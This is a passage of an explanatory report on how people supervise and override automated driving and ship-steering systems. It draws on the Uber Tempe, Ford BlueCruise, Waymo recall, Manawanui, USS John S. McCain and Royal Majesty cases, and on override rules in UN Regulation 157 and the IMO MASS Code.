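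Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person shares the monitoring and makes the operator less likely to watch a television show. Uber had cameras that would have revealed the operator's habits, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed what its operators did.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact,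 but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much further than the video suggests. Fortune reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The Tempe operator was testing a prototype, but ordinary owners supervise Level 2 systems every day. Ford's system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways as long as they watch the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary cars at night in separate crashes, killing three people in total. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. The NTSB published its findings on 31 March 2026.

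The cars' failure to brake followed largely from their design. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because radar and cameras can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and a car that brakes for a bridge may be hit from behind. Automatic emergency braking has no such speed limit, but it acts only when the combined radar and camera data reach the highest level of confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that level in conditions like these. At motorway speed in the dark, avoiding a stopped car was therefore almost entirely the driver's job. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but did not specifically say that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

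In San Antonio, on 24 February, the car was travelling at almost 75 mph towards a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in the driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds, but he was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. Eight seconds before impact, with the Honda about 270 metres away, the car warned him to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout.

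The board estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate is slightly imprecise because it includes a look away that triggered an alert 29 seconds before the crash, and so must have begun before the 30-second period. The five-second record is stronger evidence and is serious even without the estimate.

In Philadelphia, on 3 March, the driver was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The board estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. Its one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in a similar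 car and look at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time. Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver faced a charge of DUI homicide (causing a death while driving under the influence) and that no trial date had been set.

The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the limit and turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, although neither driver had turned off the braking. The NTSB (2026) presented the report and its recommendations to the US Secretary of Transportation in a letter on 14 April.

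Three of the crashes happened too early for Bainbridge's half-hour limit to explain them well. The San Antonio crash came in the 26th minute after the driver switched on the car, and the Philadelphia crash in the 16th. In Tempe, the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The evidence in all three cases suggests that the driver had chosen to look at something else, which fits complacency better than vigilance decrement. The half-hour limit may matter much more on a ship, where a watch lasts for hours.

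### How cars monitor their drivers

The older way to monitor a driver is to measure the force, or torque, that she applies to the steering wheel. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise shows a first warning after 15 seconds without torque. This method detects hands on the wheel but not where the driver is looking, and a driver can fool some systems by hanging a weight on the wheel. It also relies on people responding to reminders. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB reported on in 2017, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers of cars with torque sensors received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

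Newer systems use a camera to monitor where the driver is looking. Ford's sits on the steering column and estimates this from her eyes and head position. The software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the central screen or a side window, and counts her as attentive only when that zone is the windscreen. If she looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and usually sounds a chime. The chime comes three seconds later if she is already looking at the panel. If she keeps looking away, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning she can feel. Finally, it brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a stop.

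The San Antonio driver never reached that point, because a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the five-second count. A driver who looked at the road for 0.2 seconds in every 5.2 would watch it less than 4% of the time and might never hear a chime.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The table compares its October 2025 protocol, as the NTSB describes it, with the two Fords.

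| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, with a limit of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Even under the European standard, a determined driver could get away with watching the road only about a fifth of the time, if a brief glance is enough to restart the three-second count. That is five times as much as Ford's design required. EU law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and requires them in all new vehicles from July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, and the board wants one.

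Stricter timing would not help with every kind of inattention. Ford's camera system is not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Victor and colleagues (2018) also found that a driver can look straight at a hazard and do nothing because she expects the car to deal with it.

It is less clear how much monitoring improves attention. The alerts do get drivers to look back at the road. In Philadelphia the driver was looking towards the road again within three seconds of her warning, but 23 seconds later she hit the stationary cars. Several studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers look away for longer, or do more with their phones and screens, in Level 2 mode than when driving manually. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has tested and rated the safeguards in these systems since 2024, partly by holding up a phone-sized object and trying to defeat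 the hands-on check. Both IIHS and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, though their scores for some of the same vehicles differed. A good rating means that a car has certain safeguards, but the ratings don't measure crashes.

A different approach is to give the driver something to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) studied systems that share the steering and yield to a light touch on the wheel. The car holds its lane less precisely, which the driver can feel, so she stays more engaged. The board prefers this design to warnings alone, but it cannot work in a hands-free system such as BlueCruise, which customers pay for partly so that they can take their hands off the wheel.

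### Could supervised automation still reduce crashes?

A defender of these systems could accept everything above and reply that the total number of crashes may still fall. Suppose that a manual driver fails to deal with a share *d* of the dangerous situations she meets. With the system on, the software fails in a share *m*, and the supervising driver then fails in a share *s* of the situations that the software has left to her. Supervised driving is safer if

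*m* × *s* < *d*

If the software handles nine situations out of ten, then *m* is 0.1. The supervisor could be much less attentive than a manual driver, and the roads would still be safer as long as she was less than ten times worse than that driver.

This is a serious reply, and Bainbridge's argument does not refute it. But the average combines very different situations. When a car approached a stationary vehicle at 75 mph in the dark, Ford's system had an *m* close to 1, so any loss of driver attention added risk with no offsetting benefit. Supervised automation could prevent many minor collisions in traffic while adding a few severe ones like the San Antonio crash. The formula also leaves out dangers the software itself creates, such as braking for a bridge.

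Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking work in a Mach-E whether or not BlueCruise is on. Showing that supervised automation saves lives would therefore require comparing it with a person driving the same car manually, with those systems active, on the same kinds of road. The Philadelphia crash doesn't clearly support either side. Without BlueCruise, the driver might still have driven drunk and left her lane much sooner, or she might have driven more slowly and not held her phone.

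American crash data are too patchy to settle the matter. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, but they can report only the ones they hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff happened to read. The car's main BlueCruise module had not recorded the crash. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some crashes, and that manufacturers differ in how many they report and how they find out about them. A manufacturer may therefore report few crashes because its system is safe or because it hears about few of them.

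Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on. In 2017 the board asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles along with their crashes. It closed the request in 2026, classing NHTSA's action as unacceptable. NHTSA had planned to consult on adding automation data to the crash recorders in cars, but dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2024, the European Union has required recorders in all new passenger cars to store the state of the car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. These recorders should make it easier to establish what was switched on in a given crash, but calculating a crash rate would still require mileage figures.

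## How a person overrides the system

A supervisor who spots the danger in time still has to override the software, which is sending its own commands to the same brakes and steering. Engineers call the method of settling such conflicts *arbitration*. A switch can connect one source of commands and cut off the other. A machine can also follow the stronger command, add the two together, or let one side veto the other.

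### Brake, accelerator and steering wheel

United Nations Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, has different rules for the brake and the accelerator. The driver's braking overrides the system's whenever it would slow the car more than the system is already doing. If the driver presses the brake lightly while the system is braking hard, the hard braking can continue. Pressing the accelerator "may" override the system's control of speed, so a manufacturer can choose to have the system ignore it, and it must not make the system breach the regulation's other requirements. The difference makes sense because pressing the brake by accident is usually less dangerous than pressing the accelerator by accident.

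Braking switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver brakes firmly while holding a newspaper instead, the car slows and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering because nobody is holding the wheel.

It is harder to tell whether a driver means to override the system by steering, because people also touch the wheel by accident, with a knee or while reaching for a drink. The regulation therefore requires the driver's input to exceed a threshold that includes "a specified force and duration". It gives no figures, so the manufacturer chooses them and has to justify its choice to the body that tests the car.

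If the threshold is too low, Anna may switch the system off with her knee, and for a moment nobody is steering. If it is too high, a real attempt to steer fails or takes effect late. A designer could write the trade-off as

expected harm = *a* × *A* × P(accidental touch exceeds the threshold) + *d* × *D* × P(deliberate input falls short of it)

where *a* and *d* are how often accidental touches and deliberate inputs occur, and *A* and *D* are the harm when the car misreads them. Raising the threshold shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The required duration has a cost of its own, because a car at 130 km/h covers 18 m in half a second.

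The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness. The regulation lets the manufacturer decide whether attentiveness raises or lowers it, but the sensible choice is a lower threshold for a driver who is looking at the road, since her pull on the wheel is more likely to be deliberate. A driver might, however, look up from her newspaper, see a lorry across her lane and grab the wheel before the camera has registered her gaze. The higher threshold would then make it harder for her to take over, although a frightened driver would probably pull hard enough to exceed it.

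### When the system may suppress the driver's input

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system "at any time". Under paragraph 6.3.6, however, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it "has detected an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". A collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. After a severe failure, the manufacturer may use other override strategies, which it must declare in advance.

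The exception allows the system to suppress the driver's input only when that input itself creates the risk, not merely because the software has planned something else. For example, if a takeover request startles Anna and she steers left towards a lorry she has not seen, suppressing her input may save her life.

The sensors might instead miss a mattress in her lane and falsely detect the lorry. If she then pulled left to avoid the mattress, the same faulty sensors that made her override necessary would cause the system to block it. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by requiring a second, different type of sensor to confirm the lorry before the system suppresses her steering. If both the mattress and the lorry are real, the paragraph gives no guidance on which collision to prefer.

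These rules may eventually cover fewer new cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation on automated driving systems.

### Steering and braking without a mechanical link

In a conventional car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the system's motor turns the same mechanism, so the driver's torque and the motor's torque add together. If the motor applies 3 newton metres to the left and the driver applies 5 to the right, the steering turns right with a net torque of 2. As long as the designers have limited the motor's torque enough, the driver can overpower it even if the software never detects the override.

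A steer-by-wire vehicle has no shaft connecting the steering wheel to the road wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and a computer sends a command to motors at the road wheels. Pulling harder has no effect unless the sensors detect it. The driver's override therefore depends on electrical power, sensors and software. If the override and the automation share a computer, a single fault could disable both. Designers can duplicate the sensors, motors and power supplies, but they then have to show that one fault will not disable both sets.

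A hydraulic brake pedal still slows the car somewhat when the power fails, because the driver's foot pushes the fluid. A fully electric brake needs a backup power supply to do the same. Accelerator pedals in most modern cars have been purely electronic for years, and drivers rarely notice. However, an accelerator failure usually leaves the car coasting, while a steering failure leaves no one able to steer it.

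By-wire steering lets designers keep the steering wheel still during an automatic swerve, so it cannot spin and injure the driver's hands. Because the steering wheel does not turn the road wheels directly, it is also easier to suppress the driver's input completely.

### A helm command, from the bridge to the rudder

Ships have needed a way to arbitrate between people and autopilots for much longer than cars have. The steering system of the *Northsea Rational*, a 108-metre tanker, is a good example because Germany's marine accident investigator, BSU, examined it in detail after the ship hit a quay. BSU published its findings in *Allision with a quay wall by the tanker NORTHSEA RATIONAL in Hamburg* (2021).

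Hydraulic pumps can only turn the rudder to port, turn it to starboard, or stop. The steering modes differ in how much of the remaining work a person does.

| Mode | What the person sets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | A heading | The autopilot works out a rudder angle from the error in heading, and the steering control unit moves the rudder |
| Follow-up | A rudder angle, with a small tiller | The control unit runs the pumps until the measured angle matches the tiller |
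| Non-follow-up | A direction, by holding a button | The rudder moves until the person lets go |
| Local control | A direction, by holding a button in the steering-gear room | The rudder moves, without any command from the bridge |

To engage the autopilot, the officer switches it on and then presses a button that gives it command. A steady lamp confirms the transfer, and a flashing lamp means it failed. A different button returns command to the tiller. In non-follow-up mode, which sailors call the override, the buttons bypass the normal signal path and act directly on the hydraulics, so the helmsman has to watch the rudder indicator and release them at the right angle.

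Local control is the last resort. Someone has to go to the steering-gear room, switch the control cabinet from remote to local, and take orders from the bridge by telephone. Each of the two pumps has its own cabinet. Investigators set one to local while the bridge still controlled the other pump in follow-up mode. Whenever they moved the rudder from the steering-gear room, the bridge unit detected the error and moved it back. Even someone pressing the correct button could not keep the rudder in place until somebody switched off the bridge unit.

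The officer could return control from the autopilot to the tiller only if the tiller matched the rudder's actual angle. According to the manual, the officer had six to seven seconds to correct a mismatch. Kongsberg Maritime, which now owns the manufacturer's business, told BSU that this requirement was intentional. Someone might have knocked a tiller at another steering position, and without the requirement the rudder would have swung to that tiller's angle as soon as the officer took over.

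Requiring the tiller and rudder angles to match before control transfers prevents accidental commands but can also block deliberate ones, as a car's steering threshold can. When the rudder swings to starboard by itself, a helmsman naturally turns the tiller to port, and the resulting mismatch blocks the transfer. Kongsberg said that a changeover without matching angles is now standard.

### What the MASS Code asks for

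Under Part III, paragraph 16.5 of the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code, people should be able to override an autonomous or remote navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control", and should let people take control immediately. The *Northsea Rational*'s non-follow-up buttons would nearly meet this standard, although they still relied on the ship's ordinary pumps.

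The Code defines override as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation, so an onboard master might have to override a human operator ashore. Under paragraph 18.2.5, two places should never exercise control at the same time, and displays on board and in the remote operations centre should show which place has control. A sound design would therefore make the override cut off the other station as well as send a new command. Otherwise the two stations could send the rudder conflicting commands, as the bridge and the steering-gear room did in the investigators' test.

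An independent override is harder to achieve when the operator is ashore. If the override travels over the same satellite link as ordinary commands, a broken link disables both. The Code calls for connectivity that survives any single failure, which helps but does not make the override independent of the link. A flag state's administration can also agree to waive chapters of Part III for a particular ship, so approval under the Code does not guarantee that the ship meets paragraph 16.5.

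Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to intervene. A button can satisfy the wording of an override requirement and still leave that gap if the master learns of the danger too late to press it.

### Five conditions for a working override

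An override succeeds only if every step between the person's decision and the vehicle's response works. That gives five conditions.

- **Known:** the person knows that the override exists and how to use it.
- **Reachable:** she can get to it from where she is.
- **Independent:** the fault that makes her need it has not disabled it too.
- **Given priority:** her command prevails over the competing one.
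- **In time:** the vehicle responds before the harm occurs.

An override works only if all five conditions hold, so it can be unreliable even when each condition usually holds. If each holds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the override works only about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). These figures are invented, but they show why a designer should look for the least reliable condition before improving the others.

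The table applies the conditions to a car that meets Regulation 157 and to the non-follow-up buttons on the *Northsea Rational*.

| Condition | Car | Tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Familiar wheel and pedals; the off switch stays visible | Instructions beside the controls |
| Reachable | From the driver's seat | From the centre of the bridge, but not from its wings |
| Independent | Largely, with a mechanical link; by wire, it depends on the backups | Bypasses the autopilot and the follow-up control, but shares the pumps |
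| Given priority | Yes, with exceptions for imminent collisions and severe failures | Yes, from any mode |
| In time | Depends on the steering threshold and the driver's reaction | The rudder responds quickly, the ship slowly |

The car does best on being known. Anyone who can drive will brake or pull at the wheel without having read the manual. Its weakest link is probably independence, at least by wire, because Regulation 157's paragraphs on override contain no equivalent of the MASS Code's demand for it. (Other UN regulations cover the steering and braking equipment itself.)

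On the tanker, the buttons sat directly above the tiller and worked in every test. BSU believes that nobody tried them before the ship hit the quay, but could not establish why. The crew had practised for a steering failure five weeks earlier. In an emergency people reach for the control they normally use, which here was the tiller. Unlike the buttons, the tiller worked only under a certain condition. The investigators also doubted that the buttons would have kept the ship clear of every obstacle, because the rudder needed time to move and the ship then needed more time to turn.

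### Who can override a car with no driver?

A robotaxi has no driver, the person best placed to override the system. Its designers may lock the occupants out of the controls. There are good reasons to do so, since a passenger may be drunk, asleep, a child or unable to drive.

Elliot Slade was in a Waymo near San Francisco in May 2026 when it sped through a motorway construction zone with police in pursuit. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he saw the signs, the lights and the police, and thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the motorway and drove into a residential area. Slade understood the situation better than the software did, but he had no way to control the car.

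The usual proposal for such cases is a stop button, which is easy to know about and to reach. In most sensible designs, pressing it makes the software find a place to stop, but the software relies on the same interpretation of the road that caused the problem. A button that braked immediately would depend less on the software, but a passenger who pressed it in the fast lane might cause the crash he was trying to prevent. One compromise would be to slow the car at once, switch on its hazard lights and alert the company's remote staff while the software looks for somewhere to stop, though the passenger would still have much less control than a driver has.

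### Police and the car that would not wait

Police officers have legal authority over every driver on the road. Regulation 157 lists an approaching enforcement vehicle among the events that may require a takeover request, so a Level 3 car can ask its driver to take over. A robotaxi has to recognise the officer and obey by itself.

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A driverless Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block it with their cars, and the patrol had no communication with the company about the incident.

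The officers stopped the car only by blocking it with their own vehicles, which its software avoided hitting as it would any other obstacle. This works as an override only while officers are willing to use their vehicles as barriers.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of the company's filings with NHTSA, the federal regulator, describes an earlier crash, on 8 May, at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid him from view. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. A human driver would have known that the order still applied when she could no longer see the officer. Software that responds only to what its sensors currently detect needs an explicit rule for storing such an order and determining when it ends.

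A self-driving car that obeyed every hand signal would also be unsafe. Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a motorway it is not allowed to use. An electronic police override would be faster and clearer than hand signals, but anyone who stole or forged the credentials could use it to stop cars.

Under a British proposal for the new UN regulation's guidance document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in April 2026, self-driving systems should have strategies to detect and respond to "road safety agents". The agents' instructions include pulling over, avoiding a particular road and not overtaking, which the car on Interstate 280 failed to do. The system may hand control to a user who is ready to take over. Manufacturers could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. Letting the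 officer drive comes close to a real override, provided that the car has a steering wheel and has already stopped.

### The recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November 2026. They covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, according to AutoSpies. One recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The company had sent out a software update between mid-September and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

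Waymo did not yet have a software remedy for the recall over closed freeway lanes, so it kept its vehicles off all freeways. The filing listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, banning passenger service and driverless testing on freeways, and announced the decision six days later. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. It cited a traffic break and an incident on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel,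 and its cars continue to operate on surface streets. The company voluntarily suspended freeway service in its other markets.

Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has reason to ask for evidence, because Waymo had tried to fix the problem before. After similar incidents in April and May, it took its cars off freeways and recalled nearly 3,900 of them. The June recall notice attributed the fault partly to the software sometimes "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" over staying out of closed lanes. Waymo updated the software and began returning the cars to freeways in July, but by October they were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights,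 because most of the violations came after the company had reported the problem fixed.

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). An analysis of federal data described in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. If those figures also apply to freeways, keeping Waymo's cars off them could move some passengers into more dangerous, human-driven cars.

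Crash rates are a poor measure of whether a car obeys people. Road workers stand in a closed lane because they trust traffic to stay out of it. Eleven incursions in forty days give them reason to doubt that it will, even if no car hit them, and they have no control that would stop the next car from entering.

Unlike a passenger or police officer, the DMV can override the entire fleet with a single order. According to Freedom Bunker, this power comes from rules the department adopted in April 2026, which also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. But an order takes much longer than pressing a brake pedal. The DMV issued its order six days after the Burlingame incident, and at least three more Waymos drove into closed lanes in the meantime.

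## Operators who do not know which mode the system is in

A helmsman may know how to switch off an autopilot but fail to do so because he thinks it is already off. This is mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the system is in, and so about who or what is in control. The controls work, but he doesn't know he has to switch modes first.

An operator with mode confusion could take control at once if someone told her the true mode, but an operator who is locked out still could not. The person at the controls often cannot tell which problem she has, because in both cases she turns the wheel and nothing happens.

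Operators may wrongly believe that they have handed over a task or that they are still doing it. Anna, the commuter with the newspaper, thought her car was monitoring the road when she was supposed to be. A ship's crew may think they are steering when the autopilot or somebody at another console has control.

### How mode confusion arises

Operators are more likely to mistake which mode a system is in when it has many modes, and when those modes look alike in normal operation. Through the bridge windows, a ship on autopilot looks the same as one steered by hand while it holds its course. The difference appears only when somebody wants to turn, which may be when there is least time to work out what is wrong.

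Displays often make the mode harder to notice by showing it with a small lamp or a few letters, while the heading and position appear in large figures. The mode can also change without the operator doing anything, for example when the system switches after losing a sensor or a colleague changes the mode from another station.

Operators can also still move some controls that have been disconnected. A lever is a display as well as an input, because its position shows what the operator has ordered. If the autopilot has control, the operator can push the lever hard over and it will stay there, looking and feeling as if it were steering the ship. When the ship does not turn, the operator may conclude that the machinery has broken.

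### HMNZS *Manawanui*

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a survey and diving ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, ran onto a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu on the evening of 5 October 2024. *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* (Schuler, 2025) reports that 75 people were on board. All of them got off before the ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units under the stern that swivel to push in any direction. The officer turned the ship by swivelling them to one side and stopped it by swivelling them to push backwards. This worked only when the ship was "in hand", or under manual control, because the autopilot chose the angle when it was on. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's voyage data recorder.

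| Time | On the bridge | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The officer of the watch steers by hand | Turns to 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes back on autopilot | Holds 340° |
| 18:13:36 | The officer and his supervisor discuss machinery breakdown drills | Holds 340° |
| 18:14:47 | He uses the thruster controls to turn right | Holds 340° |
| 18:15:20 | Nobody comments on an alarm from the electronic chart | Holds 340° |
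| 18:15:53 | He sets the controls to 90° and the power to about 75% | Holds 340° |
| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard" | Holds 340° |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power | Keeps going forward |
| 18:17:00 | He orders full power | Keeps going forward |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives | Speeds up |
| 18:17:59 | The commanding officer tells him to turn instead | Hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
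| 18:27:40 | Somebody switches off the autopilot | Thrusters respond |

The officer had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between his first attempt to turn and the first impact. Nobody switched off the autopilot until nearly 13 minutes after that attempt.

The recorded figures suggest that the controls were only partly disconnected. The thrusters did not turn to the angle the officer ordered, but the ship accelerated as he added power. While he was trying to stop, its speed rose from about 6 knots to 10.7 knots at impact with the reef. This roughly tripled its kinetic energy, so the collision caused more damage than it would have if the controls had had no effect at all.

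Several signs could have shown that *Manawanui* was on autopilot. The clearest was probably her heading, which stayed close to 340° while the officer tried to turn her. A ship that has really lost her steering usually wanders, especially in a wind of 20 to 25 knots. Both thrusters were also unlikely to fail at the same moment. A mode error was much more likely, since the ship had gone into or out of autopilot four times in the previous ten minutes or so. The thruster angles were another sign, because on autopilot the port thruster pointed fore and aft while the starboard one steered. The Court used this pattern to work out the mode from the recording.

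The officer could have regained control without any of this reasoning. He wrongly thought a thruster had failed, but the crew had cards on the bridge for that failure, and the first step was to take the ship out of autopilot.

The Court found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. The crew had planned drills for engineering failures that morning but did not hold them, because the ship was too close to the reef.

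### USS *John S. McCain*

The crew of *Manawanui* did not notice that the autopilot was on. The crew of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* did not notice that steering control had moved to another console on the same bridge.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The destroyer was making 18 knots, according to Professional Mariner. The helmsman was having trouble holding the course while managing the throttles, so the captain ordered that the helmsman keep the steering and a second sailor, called the lee helm, take the throttles at the neighbouring console. Both consoles had touch screens.

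The steering was in "backup manual" mode. Paradies (2017) quotes the US Navy's explanation that in this mode crew at any of four other stations could take the steering from the helm through a drop-down menu. Control of each of the two throttles could also be transferred separately. Even if each throttle could be controlled only from the helm or the lee helm, there were 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible arrangements of control, including the one the captain wanted.

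At 05:20:39 control of the steering moved to the lee helm by mistake. Control of only one of the throttles moved with it (Paradies, 2019). The rudder returned to the centre. The ship had needed some right rudder to hold its course, so it began to turn slowly left, towards the tanker.

At about 05:21 the helmsman announced that he had lost steering. His wheel had no effect because the sailor beside him had control of the steering gear, which was working normally. The captain ordered a lower speed. Nobody had "ganged" the throttles (linked them so that both propellers respond together), and the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller kept driving hard and pushed the bow further left.

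At about 05:23 a third group took control from the aft steering station, near the stern. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* records that this station was set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder briefly swung the wrong way. The matching requirement on the *Northsea Rational* was meant to prevent this. The crew corrected the rudder and both throttles too late to avoid the collision, which happened at about 05:24, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

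Pressing the emergency override on the control console would probably have prevented the collision. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that it would have restored steering. It was also the first step in the procedure for a loss of steering. But the helmsman thought the button sent control to the aft station, Paradies reports, so he misunderstood the remedy as well as the mode. Checking the neighbouring console would also have cleared up the confusion by showing who had the steering.

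Who made the transfer is still unclear. According to Soule, a blogger who summarises the NTSB's evidence, both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch said they had been trying to transfer the throttles. The NTSB thought the transfer probably began at the lee helm. Acute fatigue, particularly the lee helmsman's, made the situation harder to sort out.

### *Royal Majesty*

In both naval accidents, the crew knew within minutes that something was wrong. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had no such warning until the night it ran aground, 10 June 1995, with more than 1,500 people on board.

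The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Within an hour, according to the NTSB's 1997 report, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its speed and heading since the last good fix, without accounting for the sideways push of wind and current. The receiver gave a short series of chirps and showed "DR" and "SOL" (for "solution") in letters much smaller than the position.

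The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's position as if it came from satellites. It was supposed to sound an alarm if that position disagreed with its own dead reckoning. But both figures now came from the same kind of estimate and agreed almost perfectly, so comparing them could not reveal an error they shared.

The ship grounded on a shoal east of Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next day, about 17 miles from where her officers thought she was. The error had grown by an average of about half a mile an hour, too slowly to notice from one check to the next. The officers plotted her position regularly, but from the same receiver. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected one and mistook it for the buoy marking the approach to Boston. The next officer never found the second buoy he was expecting, but told the master that he had seen it.

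Anyone who looked for the letters "DR" and knew what they meant would have recognized the mode. The more reliable check was to compare the position with that from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system working on the same bridge. This would have exposed the error even to an officer who had never heard of the dead-reckoning mode.

The *Royal Majesty* case is a slightly loose example of mode confusion, because the officers knew the autopilot was steering but were wrong about what it was steering by. Even so, they held a false belief about the mode for more than 33 hours.

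### Human error or bad design?

The US Navy at first blamed the *McCain* collision mostly on people. USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017) lists the main causes as "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", with poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. gCaptain quoted the Chief of Naval Operations on "multiple failures by watch standers". The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017) attributes the accident largely to "a simple human error" about who had the helm.

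Two years later, in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB agreed on most of the facts but put the blame higher up. It found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the backup manual mode all contributed. The board also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made operator errors more likely.

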